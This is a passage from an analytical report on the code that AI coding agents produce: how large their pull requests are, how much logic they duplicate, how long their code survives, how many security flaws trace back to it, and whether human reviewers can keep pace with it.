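Projects that agents built from the start are even harder to study because they have no earlier period to compare with. Only 603 of Xu and colleagues' 1,888 adopters had a genuine period before adoption, and the main analysis leaves out the rest. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents are already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and wrote almost all of the code in a large proportion of them. If agents leave the most surplus code when no human-written structure constrains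 them, the adoption studies exclude the worst cases.

Good control projects are becoming scarce for the same reason. A researcher who repeats the Cursor study on projects from late 2026 may struggle to find active ones that don't use agents, and would then be comparing heavy users with light users or with projects that don't disclose their use.

### The size of a pull request

Studies that compare agent and human pull requests disagree about which are larger, even though they draw on the same dataset.

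*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones and found that the human ones tended to be larger and touch more files. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found instead that the median human pull request changed 52 lines, fewer than the median for any agent.

The two studies count differently. Ogenrwot and Businge added up the changes in every commit, so a line revised twice before merging counts more than once, which inflates the size of heavily revised pull requests. Kraishan included pull requests that nobody merged, and took many of the agents' pull requests from projects that supplied no human ones.

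*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) made the fairest comparison. It sampled 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from popular Python projects, taking equal numbers of each from the same project and period. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in changed lines.

| Author | Median changed lines (Kraishan) | Compared with human pull requests in the same projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
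|---|---|---|
| Human | 52 | |
| Devin | 61 | Larger |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | Slightly smaller, by a negligible amount |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | Smaller |
| Cursor | 96 | No significant difference |
| Claude Code | 495 | Larger |

Copilot's pull requests are longer than people's in one column and shorter in the other, which shows how much their length depends on the projects and tasks. Claude Code's are large in both. That may be due more to what people used it for than to wordiness, since none of these studies assigned the same task to several agents.

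Typical sizes can also be a poor guide to where most of the code comes from. Ogenrwot and Businge report that human pull requests usually contained more commits, yet their totals average 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. A small number of agent pull requests must have been very large, and an auditor worried about volume should look at those as well as the median.

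Agents and people differ more clearly in how much they delete than in how much they add. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, a randomly chosen human pull request deletes more lines than a randomly chosen agent one about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. For added lines, the figure is 64%. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. People and agents both added 23 to 24 lines on average, but people removed 25.5 and agents 16.6, so the average human change shortened the code by 2.5 lines and the average agent change lengthened it by seven. The difference in removed lines was not statistically significant in this sample, so the exact numbers matter less than their agreement with Ogenrwot and Businge's larger study.

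If agents' pull requests are about as long as people's but delete less, a codebase will grow faster even when the number of pull requests stays the same. That number has also risen steeply.

### Duplicated logic

Neither adoption study found a significant rise in duplicated lines. But SonarQube mainly detects copied text, and it generally needs at least ten matching statements or 100 matching tokens in a row. If a project already has a function for checking email addresses, an agent may miss it and write another with different names and a different structure, which SonarQube would not detect.

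Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of repetition in crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in the dataset. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. For each of 617 pull requests they:

1. collected the functions it added, leaving out any that had only been moved or renamed;
2. compared each one with every function already in the project;
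3. kept the single highest similarity as the pull request's redundancy score.

The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents ignore opportunities to reuse code.

The result may partly reflect how many functions each pull request adds. The score keeps only the worst match, so a pull request with more new functions has more chances of a high score. If every new function had a 10% chance of closely resembling an old one, a pull request with one new function would have a 10% chance of containing a match, and one with five would have a 41% chance. Comparing functions instead of pull requests would avoid this problem. The study also covers only one project, and similar functions are not always interchangeable.

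Still, SlopCodeBench found that duplication nearly doubled as agents extended their own programs, so the idea is plausible. Differently worded copies are also harder to repair than exact ones, because an ordinary text search would miss them.

Reviewers seemed untroubled by the redundancy. Huang and colleagues used another model to classify the emotions in review comments across all the Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so they let the redundancy through.

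Tone is weak evidence for that, since reviewers may see no point in being angry with a program. The study also did not check whether reviewers overlooked the duplicates, or whether pull requests with more duplication got friendlier comments. Direct tests are needed to show how well reviewers catch problems in agents' code.

### How long agent code lasts

Agents might write a lot of throwaway code that projects soon rewrite or delete, which would make surplus code less of a lasting burden. GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, raised this possibility when it reported that the share of lines revised within two weeks was rising as AI assistants spread.

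*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects. It followed each line from the day its pull request was merged until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Within the first two weeks, projects had changed or deleted 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines from Devin, and 8.3% of lines from the other agents, which work under closer human supervision. By the end of the study, the figures were 34.5% for human lines and 28.0% for agent lines.

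These percentages give every pull request equal weight. Within the same project, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely than one written by a human to be changed at any given moment. The difference came from the supervised agents, mainly Copilot and Codex. When every line counted equally, there was no significant difference, because a few huge pull requests dominated the result. Devin's largest pull request contained 42% of its lines.

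Other researchers had reached different answers, so the same team checked how much the method mattered. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the data in 88 ways, varying how they tracked lines, what they counted as a change and how they calculated uncertainty. In nearly all of these analyses, code from supervised agents lasted at least as long as human code.

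Whether Devin's code changed sooner depended on the method of analysis. In comparisons across projects, it did so in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent, but in only three when the method accounted for lines in the same project changing together. The second approach is more reasonable, since a single reformatting can alter thousands of lines and should not count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

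Agent code therefore persists in repositories, which is only partly good news. A line can survive for years because it works well or because nobody has looked at it. Unneeded code may be especially likely to survive, since no one has a reason to open it.

### Corrections after merging

Agent code may need more repairs than human code, even if projects do not replace it sooner. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that agent-written lines received corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines.

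This depends on correctly guessing why someone changed a line, usually from the commit message, and the guesses can be badly wrong. In the first survival study, a keyword search for "auth", meant to find security and login work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" note that agents add to their commits. The share of changes labelled preventive was then 30% for agent code and 19% for human code. Matching whole words removed the difference. When Rahman and colleagues applied the approach of *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* to their own data, the result for corrective changes also depended on how they classified those changes.

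Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, avoided much of this uncertainty by checking whether each later pull request repaired the specific change an earlier one had made. Two people labelled a sample and a model labelled the rest. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones received such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

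This is the best evidence here that merged agent code contains more mistakes, although the absolute difference is little more than one pull request in a hundred. The difference could also reflect working habits, since someone who notices a mistake before merging fixes it in the same pull request, while a developer directing an agent may merge first and ask for a fix in a second one. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for changes that introduced bugs and found that agents' pull requests did about as well as people's, or better.

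Agents wrote about 70% of the fixes to their own pull requests. This saves people work, but each fix adds more agent-written code for someone to check.

Kraishan found that 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests were followed within 90 days by a commit that looked like a reversal, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan looked for these commits in the file each pull request had changed most, but did not confirm that they undid that pull request's changes. A sound pull request to a frequently edited file could therefore be miscounted as reversed.

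Kraishan also reports that Claude Code's changes needed far less follow-up per line, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3 for people. Most of that gap arises because Claude Code's pull requests are longer. At each group's median length, both rates amount to two or three later commits per pull request.

### Older agents and open-source projects

Even the newest of these papers mostly describe old agents. Rahman and colleagues published their 88 analyses in November 2026, and Kraishan published in September, as did Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, but all three papers cover pull requests from no later than the start of August 2025. The Cursor study's data also end that month. In Kraishan's sample of 33,596 agent pull requests, nearly two-thirds came from Codex and only 459 from Claude Code.

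Today's agents are much more capable and may reuse existing code better or need fewer corrections. But on the longer benchmark tasks that Goel and colleagues tested, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Agents may also affect companies differently from open-source projects. He and colleagues point out that a firm with compulsory code review and dedicated testers might catch problems before they accumulate. But a volunteer who finds an agent frustrating can stop using it, while an employee whose manager requires it may have to keep using it. The burst of new code that faded after two months in the Cursor study could then last much longer.

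## Vulnerabilities and failures traced to agent-written code

Projects keep agent-written code about as long as human-written code, so they keep its flaws too. Whether agents have made software less secure depends on both the total number of flaws and the rate per line or per task. If the total rises while the rate holds steady, the extra flaws come from the volume of code, and writing less would help. If the rate is also higher than in human-written code, agents are writing worse code, and shorter patches would solve only part of the problem.

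### Tracing a vulnerability to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means letting an agent write nearly everything and accepting the result without reading it closely. As the Vibe Security Radar team explains, the tracker works backwards from the repair:

1. It collects public security advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
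2. It runs git blame, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line, on the code that the fix touched. This gives a list of commits that may have introduced the flaw.
3. It checks those commits for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a note naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model reads the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether each AI-marked commit caused it.

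The last step is needed because git blame shows who last changed a flawed line, even if that was an agent that only re-indented it. The method probably works less well when the flaw is a missing check, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no faulty old line to trace.

By 24 March 2026 the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, including 43 of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks down a slightly earlier total of 74 into six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, which leaves only 18 for the eight months from May to December 2025.

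The tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% had a fix to trace. It found signs of AI in 78 advisories, or about one in 144 of those with a fix. That is not the share of vulnerabilities that agents cause, because the tracker misses AI-written code when the tool leaves no trace. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound.

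Claude Code tops the list partly because it always signs its commits, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Some developers also remove the signatures. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs commands for its users, had more than 300 advisories by March, and Zhao says its developers rely heavily on vibe coding, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases there. Zhao estimates that the true number across open-source software is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. That estimate is rough. If agents wrote all the flawed code in OpenClaw, the tracker caught only one case in fifteen there, and it cannot cover private code or unpublished flaws.

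One way around missing signatures is to classify whole projects instead of single commits. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) looks for projects that contain an agent's configuration files, then requires that AI wrote the initial commit and most of what followed. A flaw in such a project probably came from an agent even if the commit that introduced it has no signature. But the method still needs signatures on the other commits, so it could miss a project that has removed most of them.

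### Why the counts would rise anyway

The number of cases rose from six to 35, and Zhao expects it to keep growing simply because agents are writing more code. Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in February 2026. Without knowing how much agent-written code was in use each month, nobody can tell whether the rise reflects more code, worse code or a better search for cases.

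Searching for vulnerabilities has certainly increased. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The tracker's count also depends heavily on a few projects. OpenClaw accounted for more than a quarter of the first 74 cases and five of the ten most recent on the tracker's 24 March page.

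Some published vulnerabilities are not real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had reached the US government's official database. A raw CVE total includes these invented flaws, but the Georgia Tech method should exclude most of them because they normally have no fix to trace.

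Vulnerabilities in human-written open-source code often go unpatched for several years, so many of the advisories published in early 2026 probably concern code from before agents were common. The agents' share of new flaws could therefore be much larger than their share of new advisories.

### Flaws per task

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has tested language models on security since 2025. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), the test has 80 programming tasks, each of which a model can complete securely or insecurely. In the first edition, more than 100 models produced insecure code 45% of the time.

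The tasks cover four languages and four kinds of flaw, and the request contains nothing about security. The flaws are SQL injection, where an attacker's text runs as a database command; cross-site scripting, where it runs as a program in another person's browser; log injection, where it creates false entries in a system's records; and weak cryptography.

The average pass rate hardly changed for a year. It was 55% in the first edition and about the same in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), then 56% in July, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October it rose to 62%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the pass rates by kind of flaw:

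| Kind of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

A model can usually prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a safe function over an unsafe one, and recent example code mostly uses the safe one. To prevent log injection, it has to trace user input through the program to see whether it reaches a log. Vonk thinks this difference explains why models have improved at preventing cross-site scripting but not log injection.

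But the table may not describe the newest models. Vonk noticed that the four October figures average 50%, below the headline of 62%. The July figures have a similar gap, 49% against 56%. This could be because the headline covers only the latest models while the table pools every model Veracode has tested. Adding 18 models that average 62% to 100 that average 49% would give an average of about 51%, close to the table's 50%. If the table does pool them, the newest models would score about 35% on cross-site scripting, and the table would greatly understate their progress.

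The October average may also have risen because Veracode tested a different set of models, 18 instead of July's 11. The top score has barely moved, from 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025) to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol on the same 80-task test a year later (Veracode, 2026). Veracode (2026) called the 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, despite the 72% it had reported in 2025.

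Veracode chose tasks in which a security mistake is possible. Much ordinary code leaves no room for one, so the 38% failure rate does not mean that 38% of agent-written code is vulnerable. No people did the same tasks, so the test also cannot establish whether models are worse than programmers. It scores what a model writes in reply to a request, whereas a coding agent can run tests and revise its work.

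### More tasks or more lines

Veracode argues that a flat failure rate is dangerous because it now applies to much more code. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks like the ones in the test. At July's failure rate of 44%, 440 of the results contain a flaw. If the agents do 2,000 tasks at the same failure rate, 880 results contain a flaw. With the improved models and October's rate of 38%, the number is 760, which is still 73% more than the original 440.

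The failure rate would have to fall to 22% to keep the number of failures at 440, but the best models still fail 27% of the time. Agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub rose about sixfold between March and September 2026. The failure rate would have to fall to about 7% to offset a sixfold increase in tasks.

Veracode's figures support the argument about volume only when the extra code comes from doing more tasks. Veracode gives each task one verdict, however many lines the model writes. If agents did the same 1,000 tasks with half the code, its figures would give no reason to expect fewer flaws. Researchers have to count flaws per line to find out whether writing more code for the same task adds flaws.

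### Flaws per line

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses records of almost 18,000 working sessions in more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs what the agent does and records whether a person or an agent wrote each committed line. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after a commit, and counted the new security warnings in the files the commit had changed.

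| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

At face value, code that agents write almost alone has nearly four times as many warnings per line as human-written code. Doubling the size of a human-written codebase with such code would then multiply its warnings by almost five. Code that people and agents wrote together was only slightly worse than human code, so the problem would seem to be lack of human involvement more than the use of an agent. Users also kept more of the agent's lines when it worked almost alone (65% compared with 56%), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better code or less careful checking.

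But the fourfold gap is less certain than it looks. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for people. That is possible only if the mostly agent-written commits contributed no more than about 6% of the added lines, although they came from 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must have contained far more code. Very large commits often consist of copied libraries, data or generated files, which add many lines but few warnings, so they could make human-written code look safer than it is.

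A third of new warnings came from a single rule about GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases software automatically. The rule flags any project that uses an outside script through a label that the script's owner can later move to different code. This is a real risk, but an agent that sets up automatic testing for many new projects will trigger the rule often, even if the programs are sound. The one-third figure covers all commits, so it does not show how much of the gap this rule explains. The other warnings included more direct dangers, such as a Python program that put a user's text straight into a system command.

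By contrast, He and colleagues' study of Cursor in open-source projects found no significant effect of adoption on static analysis warnings when project size was held fixed. Both findings can be right, since the Cursor study counted warnings of every kind in whole projects, where people had written much of the code. Together they suggest that agent-written lines are at best about as risky as human ones, which is enough to support the argument that more code brings more risk. Neither study counted confirmed vulnerabilities.

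### What companies report

Several companies have published larger figures from their own customers or tools. Software Improvement Group, a Dutch firm that assesses software for businesses, compares systems with a benchmark of more than 30,000 others. According to its *State of Software 2026* (2026), AI-generated code makes up 1.9% of enterprise production code and carries roughly double the security risk.

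These two figures imply a small effect so far. If 1.9% of the code is twice as risky as the rest, total risk is about 2% higher than if people had written all of it to their usual standard. Veracode reports that AI writes about half of newly committed code at organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. The two shares can both be correct, because production systems contain decades of older code and many organisations have adopted the tools only recently. But if half of new code is twice as risky, the effect will grow as new code accumulates.

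*VibeGuard* (2026) proposes an automatic security check for AI-generated code. It cites a finding by CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, that such code has 1.7 times as many issues overall.

Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) covers the backlog of unfixed flaws, not where the code came from. Among applications at least a year old, 49% had long-unfixed flaws, which Veracode calls security debt, up from 42% a year earlier. The share of organisations with critical security debt rose from 50% to 60%. Veracode concludes that the backlog is growing faster than organisations can fix the flaws in it.

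These figures fit the argument about volume, but they are weak evidence about agents. They do not separate agent-written flaws from human ones, and they exclude applications less than a year old, so they miss the newest agent-built software. A company that scans more thoroughly will also find more old flaws. All of these firms profit when customers worry about code. Their counts may still be right, but outside researchers would need the number of lines scanned and the false-alarm rate to check them.

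### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has one of the longest public vulnerability records of any application apparently written largely by agents. Radical Notion, a website that compiles such records, had listed 680 CVEs for OpenClaw products by June 2026. The most common kind was faulty or missing authorisation, where the program doesn't properly check whether someone has permission to do something. None of the 680 was in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

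Several flaws in the Georgia Tech tracker are small mistakes in security-critical code. OpenClaw can take commands through chat services, and its owner can restrict who may send them. Its Feishu integration compared the sender's display name with the list of permitted users, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to match an entry. Its Synology integration let everyone in when the list was empty, although it should have blocked them.

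Either mistake could come from a few lines of code, and deleting surplus code elsewhere would not have prevented it. Code volume may still have contributed, because each chat service that OpenClaw supports gives attackers another way in. The Feishu and Synology integrations got the same kind of check wrong in different ways. If each integration has its own version of the check, which is a guess about the design, developers have to get it right many times. One shared check would be shorter and easier to audit, but an error in it would affect every service at once.

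The number of reported vulnerabilities also has causes unrelated to how the code was written. Socket, a software security company, points out that a program that connects to outside services and runs commands for people can be attacked in many places. Reports can multiply quickly once researchers start searching systematically. GitHub also makes it easy for a project to publish an advisory on its own.

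How OpenClaw's record compares with that of other software depends on the benchmark. Ozment and Schechter found 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines in OpenBSD. At that density, a program would need over 100 million lines to have OpenClaw's 680, so by that standard OpenClaw is very insecure. At Google's rate for the C and C++ code in Android, about 680,000 lines would be enough, and OpenClaw might look ordinary. OpenClaw's record therefore shows that a mostly agent-written program can have hundreds of vulnerabilities, but not that it has more per line than a similar program written by people.

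### A system built in a week

The clearest case of agents producing too much code concerns maintenance and cost. *AI coding tools raise debt & security risks, SIG warns* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a Software Improvement Group case study in which autonomous agents built a software system in a week. The agents ran up between €10 million and €15 million in token fees and produced code that was nearly unmaintainable.

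The bill is a poor guide to the system's size. Baumann and colleagues found that code that agents wrote almost alone cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines. At that price, €10 million would buy more than 350 million lines, several times the size of the Linux kernel. The system was surely much smaller, so either most of the money must have gone on rereading, rewriting and discarding code, or each line must have cost much more to write.

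Volume is a plausible cause here, because agents can write a large system in a week, faster than anyone can read and understand it. Poor structure could have the same effect in a much smaller program, as it did when agents in SlopCodeBench kept extending their own code. The case is more a warning about auditing than about attacks, because it involved code that people could barely maintain rather than a breach.

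### A source code leak and less stable releases

The leak of Claude Code's source code had little to do with code volume. Anthropic's lead developer for the product had said in late 2025 that the tool now wrote all of his contributions to it. But *VibeGuard* traces the leak to a mistake in the packaging configuration, which controls what goes into the version users download, and not to any line of application code.

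The Claude Code leak came from a faulty configuration, so it would have happened even if the program had been half as long, and a reviewer who read only the application code would have found nothing wrong. *VibeGuard* argues that vibe coders hand over build scripts and packaging rules along with the program. That makes the leak relevant to agents, but it does not establish that an agent wrote the faulty configuration. The case shows why an audit has to cover every kind of artifact an agent can change, including short ones.

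The evidence on failures in service comes from surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Encore, a company that sells development tools, summarises two years of results in *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which DORA bases on how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs. Adoption was also associated with slightly slower delivery that year. By 2025, it was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

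Stability is a rate, so releasing more often would not by itself lower it. The surveys therefore suggest that each release became more likely to fail. Larger releases could explain this, since a change with more code has more places to go wrong and is harder to test. But teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI sooner and test less, and survey data make it hard to tell which explanation is right.

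## Whether people and automated tools can check the added code

A flaw in agent-written code reaches users only if everyone who checks the code misses it. Reviewers were missing flaws in large patches before agents existed, and agents have given them much more to read. AI tools can now audit code faster than any person, but attackers can use the same tools, and someone still has to fix the flaws the tools find.

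### Patch size and missed flaws

The most direct evidence on security comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where reviewers must approve every change. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. They found the caught defects by searching the comments in 404,878 reviews for security-related words and reading the matches. They found the missed ones by tracing 239 security bugs that the project later fixed back to the changes that introduced them.

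The number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers would miss a defect. Each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching it by 0.76. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a defect in a change to one directory, the chance falls to about 43% when the change touches two.

The study cannot separate the effect of a change's length from the effect of its spread, because the numbers of changed lines, files and directories were so closely correlated that Paul and colleagues kept only directories in their model. A 1,000-line change to one file may be easier to check than 100 lines scattered over ten directories.

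More reviewers did not significantly improve the odds of catching a defect. Reviewers who had done more reviews caught fewer defects, possibly because they were tired or had less time for each review. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high in bug fixes, perhaps because a known bug makes reviewers more careful.

The kind of defect mattered a lot:

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
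|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch defects they could recognise from a few lines and miss those that depended on code elsewhere or appeared only when the program ran. Faulty access control is in the latter group. It was also the most common kind of vulnerability in OpenClaw, an assistant for which agents apparently wrote much of the code.

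The table probably exaggerates the contrast because its two columns come from different sources. A dangerous function that reviewers overlook counts as missed only if someone later reports it as a security bug, and many such functions never cause one. The study also chose its two groups separately, so the totals do not mean that reviewers catch 58% of security defects.

Reviewers also give each file less attention as a change grows. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, a file with an even chance of getting a comment in a two-file pull request would have about a 29% chance in a twelve-file one.

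The order of the files also affects whether reviewers find bugs. For *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers planted two bugs in a five-file change and varied which files reviewers saw first. According to Rahman, Codabux and Roy, the 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so the name of a file containing login code can affect how carefully someone reads it.

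The evidence is less clear on whether large pull requests leave more bugs behind. In Rahman, Codabux and Roy's data, the next change to a file was a bug fix more than 60% of the time after pull requests with two or three files, 35% after those with ten, and over 59% after those with more than twenty. This crude measure counts a file as buggy if the description of the next change includes a word such as "fix" or "error", even if the bug was not there before. The rates are also per file, so at similar rates a twenty-file pull request leaves about ten times as many buggy files as a two-file one.

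Most other research supports keeping patches small. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two studies that found review more effective on smaller changes, but notes that most open-source projects set no fixed limit on patch size.

### The advice to review a few hundred lines at a time

The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once comes from Smart Bear, a company that sells review software. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on AgileConnection, is Smart Bear's own account of a study it finished at Cisco in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers used Smart Bear's tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

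The number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than about 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

The evidence for these limits is thin. Conley points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the defect counts come from a sample of only 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. Nobody planted defects or searched the code again, so the study cannot show how many the reviewers missed.

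The drop after 200 lines could also be arithmetic. Conley also quotes the study's finding that reviewers found defects at about the same hourly rate whatever the size of the review. If every reviewer found 15 defects an hour and stopped after an hour, they would find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, 37.5 in a 400-line change and 15 in a 1,000-line change. The figure would halve whenever the size doubled, with no threshold at 200 or 400 lines.

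If that is the explanation, people can review 1,000 lines well over several sessions, and the advice about speed matters more than the advice about length. The length limit has an older precedent, though that does not make up for the missing measurements. Smart Bear's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* describes a 1976 study at IBM in which Michael Fagan developed a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines.

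### Who reads agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev, the dataset behind several of the adoption studies. But projects that skip review for agents often skip it for people too. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review.

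In those shared projects, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent pull requests and 31% of all human ones, as calculated from the paper's totals. But people did less of the reviewing on agent pull requests. Among the pull requests that had any review, people reviewed 8% of the agents' without AI help, compared with 25% of the human ones.

About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were orders to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Excluding these orders and other commands to automated tools, people left about 0.6 comments per reviewed agent pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human one. The remaining comments still include remarks such as "thanks". However, a developer who reads an agent's code before opening the pull request leaves no record of that review.

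Projects seem to choose which types of agent changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is reasonable, since tests usually do not ship. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The share of agent pull requests that projects merged without review fell steadily over the period studied.

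When people do review agents' code, they may have to work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. Reviewers also resist large patches to some extent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Reviewers seem less bothered by redundancy, judging by their mild reactions to agents' code in Huang and colleagues' study.

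### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Human reviewers catch problems that tests miss. In a March note, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

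That estimate allows for disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

The maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- The patch did not solve the problem or contained bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
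- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they got one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, which human contributors normally can. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do better.

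METR's study is good evidence that passing tests is not enough, but it doesn't show that reviewers can check large volumes of code. The human-written patches for these tasks changed about 17 lines on average. Maintainers who notice a mistake in a patch of that size might miss it among 1,000 other lines. METR also did not record security flaws separately.

### The backlog in companies

The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes a financial services company whose monthly output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines of code after it began using Cursor. It soon had a backlog of a million lines to review. Joni Klippert, the chief executive of StackHawk, a security startup working with the company, said the company could not keep up with the code or the increase in vulnerabilities.

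The article does not name the company or specify how many of the lines were tests or generated files. Klippert's business also benefits from such worries. But the numbers are plausible. If the company could still review only 25,000 lines a month, its backlog would pass a million lines in the fifth month.

Reading 250,000 lines at 400 lines an hour takes 625 hours. If each engineer reviews code for two hours a day, 20 days a month, the company needs about 16 engineers to keep pace, up from fewer than two. Clearing the backlog would take those 16 another four months, while new code kept arriving.

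Cursor's chief operating officer said that a large insurer had similarly gone from about 150,000 lines of code a week to 800,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though Cursor presumably chose a striking example.

Most individual developers produce far less. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that, by Cursor's own figures, the median user generates about 700 lines a week with the tool and a user at the 90th percentile about 9,000. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague could read the median user's weekly code in under two hours, but the heavy user's would take more than 22. A team of typical users can therefore keep up with review, but a few heavy users could produce more code than the team can read.

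Single changes can also be long. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 tasks collected from companies' production work. The median change had 1,465 lines in 15 files, which would take nearly four hours to read.

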